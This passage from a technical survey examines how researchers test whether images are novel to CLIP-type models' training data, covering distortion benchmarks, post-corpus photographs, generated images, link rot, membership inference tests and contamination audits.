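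Their fine-tuning experiment is more informative. To check that the images could still be classified, they fine-tuned a CLIP model (ViT-H, trained on LAION-2B and then ImageNet) on about 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the same distortions. The table shows the model's accuracy before and after fine-tuning, along with the best scores in the published results for other models and for people.

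| Distortion | CLIP ViT-H | After training on the distortions | Best other model | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 58.2% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 63.4% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 81.0% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 53.4% | 35.7% |

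The gain in accuracy from training on a distortion is a better sign of unfamiliarity than low accuracy, which can also occur because the distortion has removed information. Training raised accuracy on the strongest Vertical Lines images from 19.4% to 90.0%, so those images still contained plenty of information that the model hadn't learned to use. On the strongest Stickers images, accuracy reached only 14.3% even after training, probably because there was little left to recognise, so low accuracy on them isn't clear evidence of unfamiliarity.

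The Luminance Checkerboard looks as artificial as the other distortions, but the model scored 88.2% on it before any training on it. By the argument from accuracy, it would hardly count as out of distribution. Repeating the training with ImageNet-C's corruptions would be a useful comparison, because models should gain less from training on distortions that their original training data already contains. The figures for Geometric Shapes and Stickers need some caution, because the paper's breakdown by intensity implies average starting accuracies (about 12% and 45%) that differ from those in the table.

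The third piece of evidence is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of two sets of embeddings. It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. The embeddings came from a CLIP model, so the measurement depends on how a CLIP model embeds pictures that it may represent poorly.

A comparison with the undistorted photographs would also help, because it would show how much the distortions add to the FID. If the photographs had an FID of 30 from LAION (an invented number), ImageNet-C's corruptions would add 10, for a total of 40, and LAION-C's distortions would add four times as much, for a total of 70. If the photographs had an FID of 5, the additions would be 35 and 65, less than a twofold difference.

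FID is also insensitive to a small number of similar images in the training data. If one image in 100,000 in LAION-400M were glitch art, the FID would stay near 70, but a model would have 4,000 examples to learn from. The figures make it likely that LAION-C's distortions are less typical of LAION than ImageNet-C's are, but they can't establish the paper's claim that models "have not encountered" these distortions during training.

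Models also rank in much the same order on the two benchmarks. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, so about 83% of pairs of models are in the same order on both, ignoring ties. One might expect less agreement if ImageNet-C mostly measured familiarity and LAION-C mostly measured generalisation, but larger models tend to do better on both, which could explain some of the agreement.

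LAION-C applies its distortions to ImageNet validation images. Few of these have near-duplicates in the training data, but the objects in them are familiar, so LAION-C tests only one of the five ways an image can be new.

Mosaic and Stickers add another complication because their images contain other photographs. GPT-4o labelled one mosaic of a fruit "butterfly" because there were butterflies in the tiles. This counts as an error even though the label correctly describes part of the image.

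### People and models on the same distortions

Li and colleagues also tested 19 students in a darkened cabin. Each student classified 600 images, for 11,400 trials in total. Each image appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 icons. The warm-up used different distortions so that students couldn't practise on the ones in the test.

The researchers conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. The best model led by 18 to 41 points on Geometric Shapes, Stickers and the Luminance Checkerboard. The results on the other three were close, with a person ahead by 4 points on Mosaic.

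The comparison slightly favours the models. Each student seems to have seen two of the six distortions, so the best person on each was chosen from about six, while the best model was chosen from a much larger group. Each student's score on a distortion is also based on only 300 images, which gives a standard error of nearly 3 points. This could change the order in the close cases but can't explain a lead of 41 points.

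The two leading models, both from the EVA family, may have had an advantage because they were trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images. On Stickers they scored 53.4% and 40.6%, compared with 22.4% and 24.6% for the two larger CLIP vision transformers in the results. Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of training helps with partly hidden objects. If so, a distortion can be absent from the training corpus and still resemble something the model was trained on.

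The models also make different mistakes from people. The researchers measured agreement as

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of images that a person and a model both get right or both get wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose each gets 60% right. They would agree on 52% of images by chance (0.6² + 0.4²), so if they actually agree on 70%, κ is 0.18 / 0.48 ≈ 0.38. The measured values were mostly between 0.15 and 0.45. On heavily covered images, the models probably use scraps of visible background that people ignore.

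GPT-4o scored 54.1% overall and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, but both models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do. The images and code are public. The researchers ask people not to train on them, but later training sets may contain pictures distorted in the same ways.

### Photographs made after the corpus

A photograph taken after a crawl ended cannot be in the resulting corpus. However, the recorded date for most online images is not the date they were taken.

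| Date | What it records | What can go wrong if it is later than the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | When someone took or made the picture | The camera's clock may be wrong, or the photograph may show an older picture |
| Upload | When someone put this file online | Other copies may have been online for years |
| First crawl | When an archive first saved the image and its text | The file itself may have been online for years |

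The makers of ImageNet-V2 used the first two together. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* reports that they first searched Flickr for images both taken and uploaded between July 2012 and July 2013, just after the final release of ImageNet's 2012 competition data. Those images were newer than ImageNet's but already years old when OpenAI and LAION collected their data. Udandarao and colleagues also filtered by date for Let It Wag!. If such a filter uses the upload date, a 1980s photo of an aircraft can pass it.

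Staging new photographs avoids this problem. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to photograph objects in their own homes. Each worker chose an object they had available, such as a teapot or a chair, from a short list. The software then picked a random combination of room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), viewpoint (one of three) and rotation (one of 50). An animated box showed how to turn the object, and the worker lined the object up with the box on the phone's camera screen.

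This method produces pictures that people rarely share. Barbu and colleagues point out that people post photographs on Flickr that they want others to see, so the photographs tend to show objects in typical places and positions. ObjectNet includes chairs lying on their backs and household goods in the wrong room. Classifiers trained on ImageNet did 40 to 45 percentage points worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

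The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and the researchers kept 50,000. In 23% of the submissions, the worker didn't have the object and photographed a picture of one on a screen instead. The researchers removed these because models recognise them very easily. They would also have contaminated the test set, because a new photograph of an old web image is a near-duplicate of that image despite its recent date.

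Radford and colleagues relied on ObjectNet's date to rule out copies in CLIP's training data. But ObjectNet appeared in 2019, and researchers at Apple later described CLIP's training data as running up to 2020, so people outside OpenAI can't tell how reliably the date rules out copies. The date doesn't rule them out for LAION and DataComp, because their crawls continued after ObjectNet's release. The search of LAION-400M still found no near-duplicates of ObjectNet images, probably because the workers took these pictures for a dataset and had no reason to post them on web pages with captions.

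Barbu and colleagues put a one-pixel red border around every image to make leaks easier to find. Users have to remove the border before testing a model. Anyone can search a corpus for images with the border, although cropping an image would remove it.

ObjectNet's images are novel in how they combine object, position and room, but the objects are ordinary, and phone snapshots are among the most common kinds of picture online. The method also limits which objects the test can include. The researchers started with 420 household objects and dropped those that were hard to move, dangerous, private, alive or too rare, which left 313 classes.

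Test images made after the training data was collected can also show new concepts. *Learning without Forgetting for Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduces TV100, a test of recognising television series released after 2021. CLIP can't have learned the names of series that nobody had announced. But the researchers started with about 800 series and selected challenging ones that CLIP did not recognise, then described its score of only about 10% as surprising. The score reflects both the date and the selection, and testing a random sample of the 800 would have separated the two effects.

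### Tests by year

The most direct evidence on the effect of a late date comes from Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023). *TiC-CLIP* adds dates from 2014 to 2022 to 12.7 billion of DataComp's image-text pairs. Each pair's date is that of the earliest Common Crawl snapshot containing it. For 10,000 Flickr images, these dates correlated clearly with the true upload dates.

They then built a retrieval test for each year. On pairs from 2021 and 2022, OpenAI's CLIP models scored about 8% lower than models trained on more recent data. On the usual ImageNet variants, though, OpenAI's models had looked slightly more robust than the newer ones.

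The newer models may have had an advantage because their training data and the test pairs both came from Common Crawl. Garg and colleagues checked this by training models on DataComp without the test pairs, and the pattern remained.

The gap depended heavily on what the images showed:

- It was much larger for captions that mentioned COVID.
- On pairs from Flickr, the older and newer models held up about equally well over time.
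- On images of ImageNet's classes, the drop was only about 1% on average.
- Motor vehicles were an exception, with a drop of about 4% according to the paper's main text and 7% according to its appendix.

OpenAI's models therefore had little trouble with new photographs of familiar things, but struggled where the world had changed, as with the pandemic and new car models. Some classes also changed in meaning, such as "mask", which used to label images of masquerade masks and later labelled images of surgical ones.

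Garg and colleagues also trained their own models on the data year by year, so they knew exactly which years each model's training data covered. Their largest models averaged 68.5% on retrieval for the latest year in their training data and 57.1% for later years. For classifying images into ImageNet's classes, the averages were 56.7% and 54.3%. These averages cover different mixtures of models and years, so they show the effect of time only roughly, but the drop was much larger for retrieval. Recent photographs of ImageNet classes would therefore be a poor test of new content.

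Even content from before a corpus's end date can be rare in it. Garg and colleagues found that DataComp's best filter, which relies partly on an existing CLIP model, kept relatively more old data than new. Models trained on the filtered data did about 6% better on standard tests but more than 5% worse on the tests by year. If a corpus that runs to 2022 is filtered this way, it may contain fewer pictures of recent things than its date suggests, probably because the older model doesn't recognise them.

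### Generated and rendered pictures

An image generator can produce any number of new pictures, including scenes that would be hard to photograph. *ImageNet-D* (2024) presents a test set of objects with varied backgrounds, textures and materials, generated with the standard version of Stable Diffusion. These pictures are new, but Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, as many CLIP models were, so the pictures may still resemble those models' training data.

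Generators are trained to imitate their data. If the training works well, then roughly

p_gen(image | prompt) ≈ p_train(image | caption = prompt)

An image generated from the prompt "a photo of a dog on a beach" should look like the pictures in LAION with similar captions. A test set of such images could be closer to LAION than a set of staged photographs like ObjectNet. The novelty comes mainly from the choice of prompts. A test-maker can change how often each combination appears by asking for a glass saxophone or a swan in a kitchen.

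As with ImageNet-AO, a model may fail because the generated pictures are wrong, since generators are least reliable for rare concepts. Udandarao and colleagues used three generators to make pictures of 25 very rare concepts and 25 frequent ones, then found the most similar real photograph for each picture. With Stable Diffusion XL, that photograph showed the right concept 13 percentage points less often for rare concepts than for frequent ones. The gaps for the other two generators were 11 and 8 points. The researchers also inspected pictures by eye and saw aircraft with missing parts and birds of the wrong species.

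A generated test set needs at least two checks. People have to confirm that each image matches its label, and someone has to search the training data for close neighbours, as with photographs. Web data collected in the past few years also contains many generated images, so newer models may already have been trained on images with the typical faults of generators.

Those faults could be useful in a test because they include things that no camera could record. *RoboGaze* (2026) introduces RoboGazeBench, a set of 914 clips of robots handling objects, made by five video generators. People marked the moments where something went wrong, such as a hand passing through a cup. The benchmark tests whether vision-language models can find these failures, but it doesn't test CLIP. The researchers held back clips from two of the generators while developing their own evaluation method, so those clips are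 new to the method but not necessarily to the models it uses. A frame of a hand passing through a cup is probably rare in web data, but most frames in the same clip may look like ordinary robot footage.

Computer graphics avoid the link to LAION because a rendering program follows rules that people wrote and doesn't learn from web images. OpenAI found no copies of CLEVR's rendered scenes in CLIP's training data. But the training data can still contain similar images. Radford and colleagues report that CLIP does well at reading sentences rendered as images, which they attribute to the large amount of digital text in its training images.

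CLIP did much worse on MNIST's handwritten digits. It scored 88%, lower than logistic regression on the raw pixels, which is one of the simplest methods available. Although MNIST dates from the 1990s and is one of the best-known datasets in machine learning, Radford and colleagues found almost nothing resembling its digits when they searched CLIP's training data for near-duplicates and pictures with similar content. They therefore describe MNIST as "truly out-of-distribution" for CLIP. No one has yet run such a search for LAION-C's six distortions.

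## What can be shown when the training data is closed or partly released

Radford and colleagues could call MNIST out of distribution for CLIP because they could search CLIP's training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat that search. How much outsiders can check about a model depends on what its developer released.

| What outsiders have | Example | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Images and captions | CLIP models that a team trained on its own stored data | Everything |
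| Links and captions | OpenCLIP models trained on LAION or DataComp | All the captions, and the images still online |
| The collection recipe | MetaCLIP, MetaCLIP 2, Perception Encoder | A new corpus built in a similar way |
| The developer's overlap report | OpenAI's CLIP | Results for the test sets the developer chose |
| A short description | SigLIP 2 | Almost nothing |

OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP. MetaCLIP, MetaCLIP 2 and Perception Encoder come from Meta, and SigLIP 2 comes from Google.

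MetaCLIP follows OpenAI's recipe as closely as outsiders can. According to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), it starts with image-text pairs from Common Crawl and balances them using a list of concepts derived from OpenAI's. Meta also published how many pairs matched each entry on the list, so outsiders can look up roughly how often captions mention a concept. But the recipe doesn't reproduce OpenAI's data. Models with the same architecture score higher on ImageNet when trained on MetaCLIP's data than on OpenAI's, so the two datasets probably differ in ways that matter.

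SigLIP 2 was trained on WebLI, a Google dataset of 10 billion images with text in over 100 languages. We can tell from this description that counting English captions would miss much of the data, but we can't tell whether any particular image, style or concept is absent.

### When links stop working

LAION and DataComp distribute links to images, which stop working when people delete the images or close the websites. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could retrieve about 94% of LAION-400M's images, and Abbas and colleagues only 58%. Missing images can only reduce the number of copies of test images that an audit finds, so they bias it towards finding no overlap.

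If a share a of the images is still available and links die at random, the chance of missing all k copies of a test image is

(1 − a)^k

When 94% of the corpus is available, an audit misses 6% of the test images that have one copy in the full corpus. When 58% is available, it misses 42% of the test images with one copy and 7% of those with three. At 58%, a true overlap of 5% would be measured as 2.9% if every copied image had only one copy.

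An audit that finds no copies can still be informative if the test set is large. Suppose an auditor searches for 10,000 test images with a detector that recognises 80% of copies, and finds none. Even at the lower availability of 58%, the true overlap is below about 3 / (10,000 × 0.58 × 0.80) = 0.06%, with 95% confidence. For 500 test images, the limit is 1.3%.

Links don't break at random, though. When a website closes, all its images disappear together, including duplicates. If a test set's images came mostly from that website, the audit could miss nearly all the overlap. An auditor can check for this by comparing the share of dead links across websites.

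An auditor can still measure the CLIP similarity between a test image and a training image that is no longer online if the training image's embedding was published. Gadre and colleagues published image and text embeddings from two CLIP models for every pair in DataComp's pool, and Schuhmann and colleagues published image embeddings for LAION-400M, along with indices for searching them. But CLIP embeddings are poor at distinguishing copies from lookalikes, and nobody can check a match by eye once the image is gone.

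DataComp also includes a SHA-256 hash of each image to guard against data poisoning. If someone buys an expired web address and puts a different picture there, the hash will no longer match. An auditor can also use the hash to check whether a test image is an identical file to a training image whose link is dead.

LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. In August 2024 LAION released Re-LAION-5B, which omits 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. Removing so few links from a set of billions has almost no effect on an estimate of overlap. But for the eight months between the two events, teams without their own copy had no official source for the data, and more links stopped working.

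A list of links also isn't an exact record of a model's training data. Two teams that train on "LAION-400M" at different times will have downloaded different sets of images. If a test image matches an entry in the list, the model was therefore very likely trained on it, but only the training team's own files can confirm this.

### An open corpus in place of a closed one

When the training data is closed, an auditor can search an open corpus for the test pictures. LAION is the usual substitute for the training data of OpenAI's CLIP, since both datasets come from the public web. A match in LAION shows that the picture was online with a caption, so OpenAI may have collected it too. If LAION has no match, OpenAI may still have collected the picture from a page that LAION missed.

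Suppose 5% of test images have copies in the closed corpus. The open corpus also has a copy of 40% of those, and of 2% of the other test images (all invented numbers). A match then raises the probability that the closed corpus has a copy from 5% to

(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 51%

Finding no match lowers the probability only from 5% to 3.1%.

Using LAION as a substitute for OpenAI's training data works better for styles and concepts than for single images. The same concepts tend to be rare in different web corpora, so a concept that is rare in LAION is probably rare in OpenAI's data. If around a fifth of LAION consists of renditions, another large web corpus very likely contains some too, unless its makers filtered them out. It is therefore fairly safe to say that ImageNet-Sketch is not new in style to OpenAI's CLIP. It is much harder to show that a style is absent, because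 a small collection on one website could supply thousands of examples.

### Relying on the developer's report

A developer can search the real training data for an overlap report, as OpenAI did, but outsiders have to accept the developer's choice of test sets, detector and threshold.

Ferragu, Chagniot and Coyette (2024) used such a report in *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification*. They tested CLIP on 12 image collections and compared it with models trained on far less data. In their results, they marked five collections with a question mark because OpenAI gave no overlap figures for them, and one, drawn from CIFAR-100, with an asterisk because overlap had significantly improved CLIP's score.

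Marking the unknown cases is good practice, and other papers could easily copy it. The asterisk is less reliable than it looks, because OpenAI had found that many of its CIFAR-100 matches were false. Ferragu and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between the collections with possible overlap, where CLIP beat the best earlier methods on three, and those without, where it did so on four. This is weak evidence about the effect of overlap, because the collections also differ in subject and difficulty.

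CLIP did poorly at matching pictures of fungi to their scientific names, and Ferragu and colleagues suggest that the names are largely out of distribution for CLIP. They may be right, but the low score doesn't establish this, because many fungi look alike and a model could confuse them even after seeing each name thousands of times.

### Testing whether a model saw an image

A membership test estimates from a model's behaviour whether a particular example was in its training data. Examples that were in the training data are called members. The test requires access to the model but not to the training data. Researchers developed these tests mainly to study privacy.

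Ko, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Membership Inference Attacks Against Large-Scale Multi-Modal Models*, devised three tests for CLIP models:

1. **Cosine test.** Training pushes the embeddings of matching images and captions together, so members should have higher similarity. The test calls a pair a member if the cosine is above a threshold.
2. **Altered images.** Cropping, rotating or otherwise changing an image lowers its similarity to its caption, and Ko and colleagues observed a larger drop for members. The test adds these drops to the original cosine.
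3. **Trained classifier.** The tester collects pairs that can't be members, for example because people posted them after the model's release. From a second pool of unknown status, the tester takes the pairs with unusually high cosines as probable members. A classifier then learns to separate the two groups by their embeddings.

The table shows results for three models trained on LAION-400M and three trained on CC12M. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. The other columns show the share of members each test finds when it wrongly flags 1% of non-members.

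| Test | AUC, LAION | Members found, LAION | AUC, CC12M | Members found, CC12M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.75–0.79 | 5–8% | 0.67–0.70 | 2–4% |
| Altered images | 0.76–0.80 | 8–9% | 0.71–0.74 | 8–9% |
| Trained classifier | 0.92–0.94 | 72–76% | 0.79–0.82 | 33–40% |

The strong result in the last row was measured on members and non-members from different datasets. For the LAION models, the members were LAION pairs, and the non-members came from Conceptual Captions and COCO. A test could therefore succeed by recognising LAION's style of image and caption. Ko and colleagues defend the use of different datasets as realistic, since a real auditor would also have to collect non-members from another source.

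LAION's makers used OpenAI's CLIP to filter out pairs with low cosines, so the remaining pairs have high cosines. A CLIP model that was not trained on LAION would probably also give them higher scores than most COCO pairs. For the models trained on CC12M, LAION's pairs were among the non-members, so the filter should have made the cosine test less accurate. The test did do worse on these models. Ko and colleagues suggest overfitting as the reason, but overfitting usually makes members easier to identify. The AUC for these models was still well above 0.5, so the test may also be detecting membership to some extent.

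Another of their results points the same way. When they chose the "probable members" at random from the mixed pool instead of by high cosine, the classifier for the largest LAION model still found 70.7% of members, against 72.0% with their preferred setting. Most of the pool were true members, so even random choices gave the classifier useful examples. But selecting by cosine, which is supposed to be the trace that training leaves, added little. A good control would run the same test on a CLIP model that never trained on LAION. If the test also identifies LAION's members there, it is detecting the data's source rather than its use in training.

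### Dates and sources that look like membership

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) shows that this problem is common. On all eight published collections of members and non-members it examined, simple methods that used no model separated the two groups better than the best published membership tests. Ko and colleagues' data wasn't among the eight, but it has the same weakness.

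A difference in date was often enough to separate members of the training data from non-members. One collection used older Wikipedia pages as members and pages about events from 2023 onwards as non-members. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best membership test found 43.2% of the members, while a classifier that only looked at which words a page contained found 94.7%. Texts differed even across a one-month gap. Research papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a file label for a conference with a March deadline.

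A third example, LAION-MI, involves images. Its makers took the non-members from LAION's multilingual data, translated the captions into English and filtered them to resemble the members. Das and colleagues still identified 8.9% of the members at a 1% false-alarm rate by looking for telltale words and letters in the captions, compared with 2.5% for the best membership test. *FiMMIA* (2025), however, rates LAION-MI as mostly free of differences between members and non-members, unlike most of the collections it checked. Both findings may be right, because *FiMMIA* measured how well a classifier separates the two groups on average, while Das and colleagues looked for a few unusual captions that reveal which group they belong to.

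Membership tests can fail when researchers greatly reduce the differences between members and non-members. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025) studies generative vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. In an earlier collection, image embeddings alone separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.949. In a new collection with much smaller differences, every membership test scored between 0.407 and 0.527, close to guessing. Membership might be easier to detect in CLIP models, but that would need a similar check.

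Two other membership tests for CLIP-type models have weak comparison groups. *EncoderMI* (2021) makes ten altered versions of an image and measures how similar their embeddings are. When applied to OpenAI's CLIP, without access to the training data, it can only compare "potential members" with known non-members. *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* (2026) starts from a text, such as a person's details, and searches for an embedding that matches it. It repeats the search from several random starting points and compares the results with those for meaningless strings. This comparison needs real but unseen text as a control, because ordinary text differs from gibberish in many ways besides whether it was in the training data.

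Even a sound test would be hard to use on a whole test set. Suppose it finds 7% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. If it flags 1.2% of the test images, the estimated share of members is

(0.012 − 0.01) / (0.07 − 0.01) ≈ 3.3%

But if the true false-alarm rate for this kind of image is 1.2%, the share is zero. The auditor would need to know the false-alarm rate to within a few tenths of a point, for unseen images that match the test set in date, source and style. Even then, the answer would cover only the individual images, not whether the training data contained their styles and concepts.

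### An audit that downgraded its own findings

*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) audits generative models on sets of questions about medical images. The models' training data was not fully available, so the paper combines an open stand-in corpus with tests of the models' behaviour. Several results that first looked like contamination had other explanations.

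They used about 1.85 million figures from medical papers as the stand-in. They flagged a test image if it was closer to its nearest figure than 99% of a sample of figures were to their own nearest neighbours. With one image encoder, this flagged 19.8% of the images in the SLAKE benchmark, and with a stricter encoder, 4.2%. They inspected all 20 flagged images. In 19 cases the match showed the same view of a different patient, and at most one was a real duplicate.

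A general-purpose encoder gives all chest X-rays similar embeddings, as happened with footballs in OpenAI's first search for copies. The choice of encoder also affected the results on the control, VQA-RAD, which Xu and colleagues consider clean. The stricter encoder flagged 0.9% of its images and the other flagged 4.9%.

The behavioural tests used the probabilities that the models assigned to the benchmark's answers. Two models had the same 25 "suspiciously easy" questions on SLAKE, which Xu and colleagues interpreted in an early draft as a sign of shared training data. They withdrew that interpretation after they added BLIP-2, a general model with no documented medical training, and found nearly the same pattern.

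Another test checked whether a model assigned a higher probability to a benchmark in its published order than in random orders, as it might if it had been trained on the published file. One model tested positive on the PathVQA benchmark, but so did BLIP-2, probably because PathVQA groups questions about the same picture. Positive results remained after the controls for one model on SLAKE and for all five medical and general models on a copy of a fourth benchmark, OmniMedVQA.

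These behavioural tests don't apply directly to CLIP, which doesn't predict text word by word, but a control is still useful. Someone who suspects that a CLIP model was trained on a test set can run the same analysis on a model that almost certainly wasn't, such as one trained on DataComp after its makers had removed copies of that test set. Ideally, the evidence that the control wasn't exposed should be stronger than a lack of documented exposure, because BLIP-2's web data could have included medical images.

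### Splitting test images by alignment

Teterwak and colleagues used the alignment between a test image and its correct label to measure how well the model had learned that image, rather than examining what was in the training data. The measure requires no training data, so it works however much of that data has been released.

The researchers used a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M to score how well each image in five collections matched its label. They discarded images that scored below 0.15, including 12.4% of one collection, because too many of the labels were wrong, and images that scored above 0.4, because these often had the label written in the picture. They called the remaining images "in-pretraining" if they scored at least 0.21 and "out-of-pretraining" if they scored lower.

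| Model | High alignment | Low alignment |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Best single fine-tuning method | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Model also trained on the test style | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Part of the gap in the first row follows from how CLIP classifies images. It chooses the label with the highest cosine, so images with a low cosine for the correct label will produce more errors. Teterwak and colleagues also set the threshold of 0.21 at the point where accuracy began to rise.

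The last row is more useful because it helps separate images that are hard for any model from those a model could learn with suitable training. On pictures from wildlife cameras, CLIP got only 4.5% of the low-alignment images right, and the best fine-tuning methods reached 24.9%. A model trained on other pictures from the same cameras got 83.2% right. The pictures therefore contain enough information to classify most of them, so unfamiliarity is a plausible explanation for CLIP's low score. On DomainNet, the same kind of training reached only 48.8%, so many of its low-alignment images are simply hard or have doubtful labels.

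Teterwak and colleagues found that in four of the five collections, images with smaller objects tended to have lower alignment. A photograph labelled "car" could score low because most of it showed historic buildings. LAION may still contain many such street scenes, with captions that name the buildings.

### Making a model forget a style

A model made to unlearn a style might stand in for one that never saw it. Son and colleagues tried this with DomainNet in the paper that introduces CLIP-DCA, a fine-tuning method. Their distance scores measure distance from ImageNet rather than from CLIP's training data, so unlearning was their only direct attempt to deal with what CLIP had already seen.

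They attached a small classifier to CLIP's image encoder and trained it to tell DomainNet images from random noise, while training the encoder to make the two indistinguishable. To preserve CLIP's other abilities, they continued ordinary training on 595,000 image-caption pairs. The middle column of the table shows the effect of that training alone.

| Test set | Original CLIP | Ordinary training only | With unlearning |
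|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet doodles (Quickdraw) | 12.1% | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5% | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet | 54.2% | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3% | 31.5% | 30.7% |

A third of the fall in Quickdraw accuracy, from 12.1% to 0.3%, came from ordinary training rather than targeted forgetting. ImageNet wasn't a target, but accuracy on it also fell, from 54.2% to 48.8%, and about two points of that drop came from ordinary training.

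After unlearning DomainNet, the model's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell by only 1.6 points, less than it fell on ImageNet's photographs. This is the clearest sign that the model did not forget sketches as a style. Training without renditions, by contrast, had sharply lowered accuracy on renditions but not on photographs. Unlearning DomainNet seems to have made the model worse at recognizing DomainNet's own images, including ordinary photographs, while leaving most of its knowledge of drawings intact.

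Son and colleagues used the altered model to compare fine-tuning methods on other test sets, and it may be a harder starting point for them. But the altered model can't show how CLIP would perform on a style absent from its training data. Researchers could check an unlearning method by applying it to a model trained on LAION and comparing the result with a model trained on LAION-Natural. If the two made similar errors on drawings, unlearning would be a more credible substitute for retraining.

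### OODBench and circular evidence

Lin and colleagues, who consider the usual definition of OOD ill-defined for such models, built OODBench to test models with closed training data as well as open ones. It consists of about 40,000 yes-or-no items, each asking whether an image contains a certain object. They chose the difficult items as follows:

1. Take photographs with labelled objects from COCO, LVIS and two collections of street scenes, nuScenes and Cityscapes.
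2. Use CLIP and BLIP-2 to score how well each labelled object matches its image.
3. Call the pair OOD if its score is below a threshold or if another category scores higher.
4. Put pairs that both models flag in a "hard" group and pairs that only one flags in a "simple" group, then have people check a sample.

Their justification starts from a property of contrastive training. A perfectly trained model's score for image x and text c would be

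f(x, c) = τ · log[ p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c)) ] + b(x)

The logarithm measures how much more often the image and text occur together than they would by chance. The constant τ sets the scale, and b(x) depends only on the image. Lin and colleagues conclude that a low score means the model learned little about the pairing.

The fraction inside the logarithm equals p(c|x) / p(c), so a rare concept scores higher than a common one when the image makes both equally likely. The formula therefore doesn't support a link between low scores and rarity. Suppose an image gives a text a probability of 50%. The logarithm is 1.6 if the text normally has a probability of 1 in 10, and 13.1 if it normally has a probability of 1 in a million. The term b(x) also varies between images, so the formula justifies comparing several texts for one image but not applying the same threshold to all images.

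Lin and colleagues offer three further pieces of evidence that the selected pairs are OOD, starting with a search of open models' training data. They applied their selection rules to the training portions of their source collections, then measured what share of the resulting pairs had a match in each model's corpus. They counted the pairs as OOD for a model if the upper confidence limit on that share was at most 5%. This held for 49 of 50 models, so they infer that it would hold for at least 89% of comparable models.

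That inference treats the 50 models as independent draws, but open models often share training data. The low overlap is also surprising, because Lin and colleagues name COCO among the datasets that vision-language models often use, and LVIS adds new labels to COCO's photographs. The overlap may have been low because a match required the selected object as well as the image. If a model trained on a street photograph with the caption "a man riding a bike", the pair of that photograph and "handbag" might not count as a match, even though the image was in the training data.

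The second piece of evidence concerns the benchmark, which uses the validation portions of the same collections. Using maximum mean discrepancy, Lin and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the selected training and validation pairs, so they applied the overlap result to both. But this similarity can also support the opposite conclusion, because if a model trained on COCO's training portion, test images with the same distribution are in-distribution for it in the ordinary sense.

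For closed models, the evidence is a drop in accuracy. Most of the models scored 20 to 30 points lower on the hard group than on ordinary pairs, and GPT-4o scored 26 points lower. Because the drops were in the same range for closed and open models, Lin and colleagues conclude that the hard pairs are out of distribution for the closed models too.

This reasoning is circular because they selected pairs that two vision-language models had scored badly, then used other vision-language models' errors as evidence that the pairs were outside those models' training data. A handbag that covers 20 pixels would produce the same errors, however many small handbags the training data contained. The fall in accuracy shows that the models share a weakness, but it doesn't show why. Knowing about the weakness is still useful, especially for driving scenes, where missing a pedestrian is dangerous.

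Training a model on the selected pairs from the training portions and testing it on the benchmark would help to separate the explanations, as training did for LAION-C. A large gain would suggest that the pairs had been unfamiliar, and a small one that the objects are hard to see. Matching the hard and ordinary pairs by object size would also help.

### The strongest claim at each level

The claims in the table are valid only if the auditor has checked the detector and chosen suitable thresholds. At every level, photographs taken after a model's release can't be in its original training data.

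| What outsiders have | Strongest claim they can make |
|---|---|
| Images and captions | "We found no copies in the training data, and at most this share of it has the test set's style." Retraining can also show how much accuracy depends on the images removed. |
| Links and captions | The same claim about copies and style for the images they could retrieve, with an estimate of what the dead links might hide. They can count concepts in all the captions. |
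| The collection recipe | "A corpus built in this way contains few such images, so the original probably does too." They can't rule out individual copies. |
| The developer's overlap report | "The developer found this much overlap, using this method." The claim covers only the test sets in the report. |
| A short description or nothing | "This model does badly on these images." A match in an open corpus can suggest that the model has seen them, but no search or score can show that it hasn't. |

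## Building and auditing a test set: a worked example

Suppose a team wants to know how well a CLIP model recognises drawings after training almost entirely on photographs. Its training set is LAION-Natural, the 57 million photographic image-text pairs that Mayilvahanan and colleagues selected from LAION. The team plans a test set of 4,000 line drawings, 100 for each of 40 animals. This test set is hypothetical, and all the figures about it are invented.

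### Stating the claim

The team can't assume that LAION-Natural contains no line drawings, because the filter used to build it was imperfect and more than a million of its images may not be photographs. To estimate how many are line drawings, the team labels 3,000 random images by hand and finds six, or 0.2%. With 95% confidence, the true share is below about 0.4%, or 230,000 drawings.

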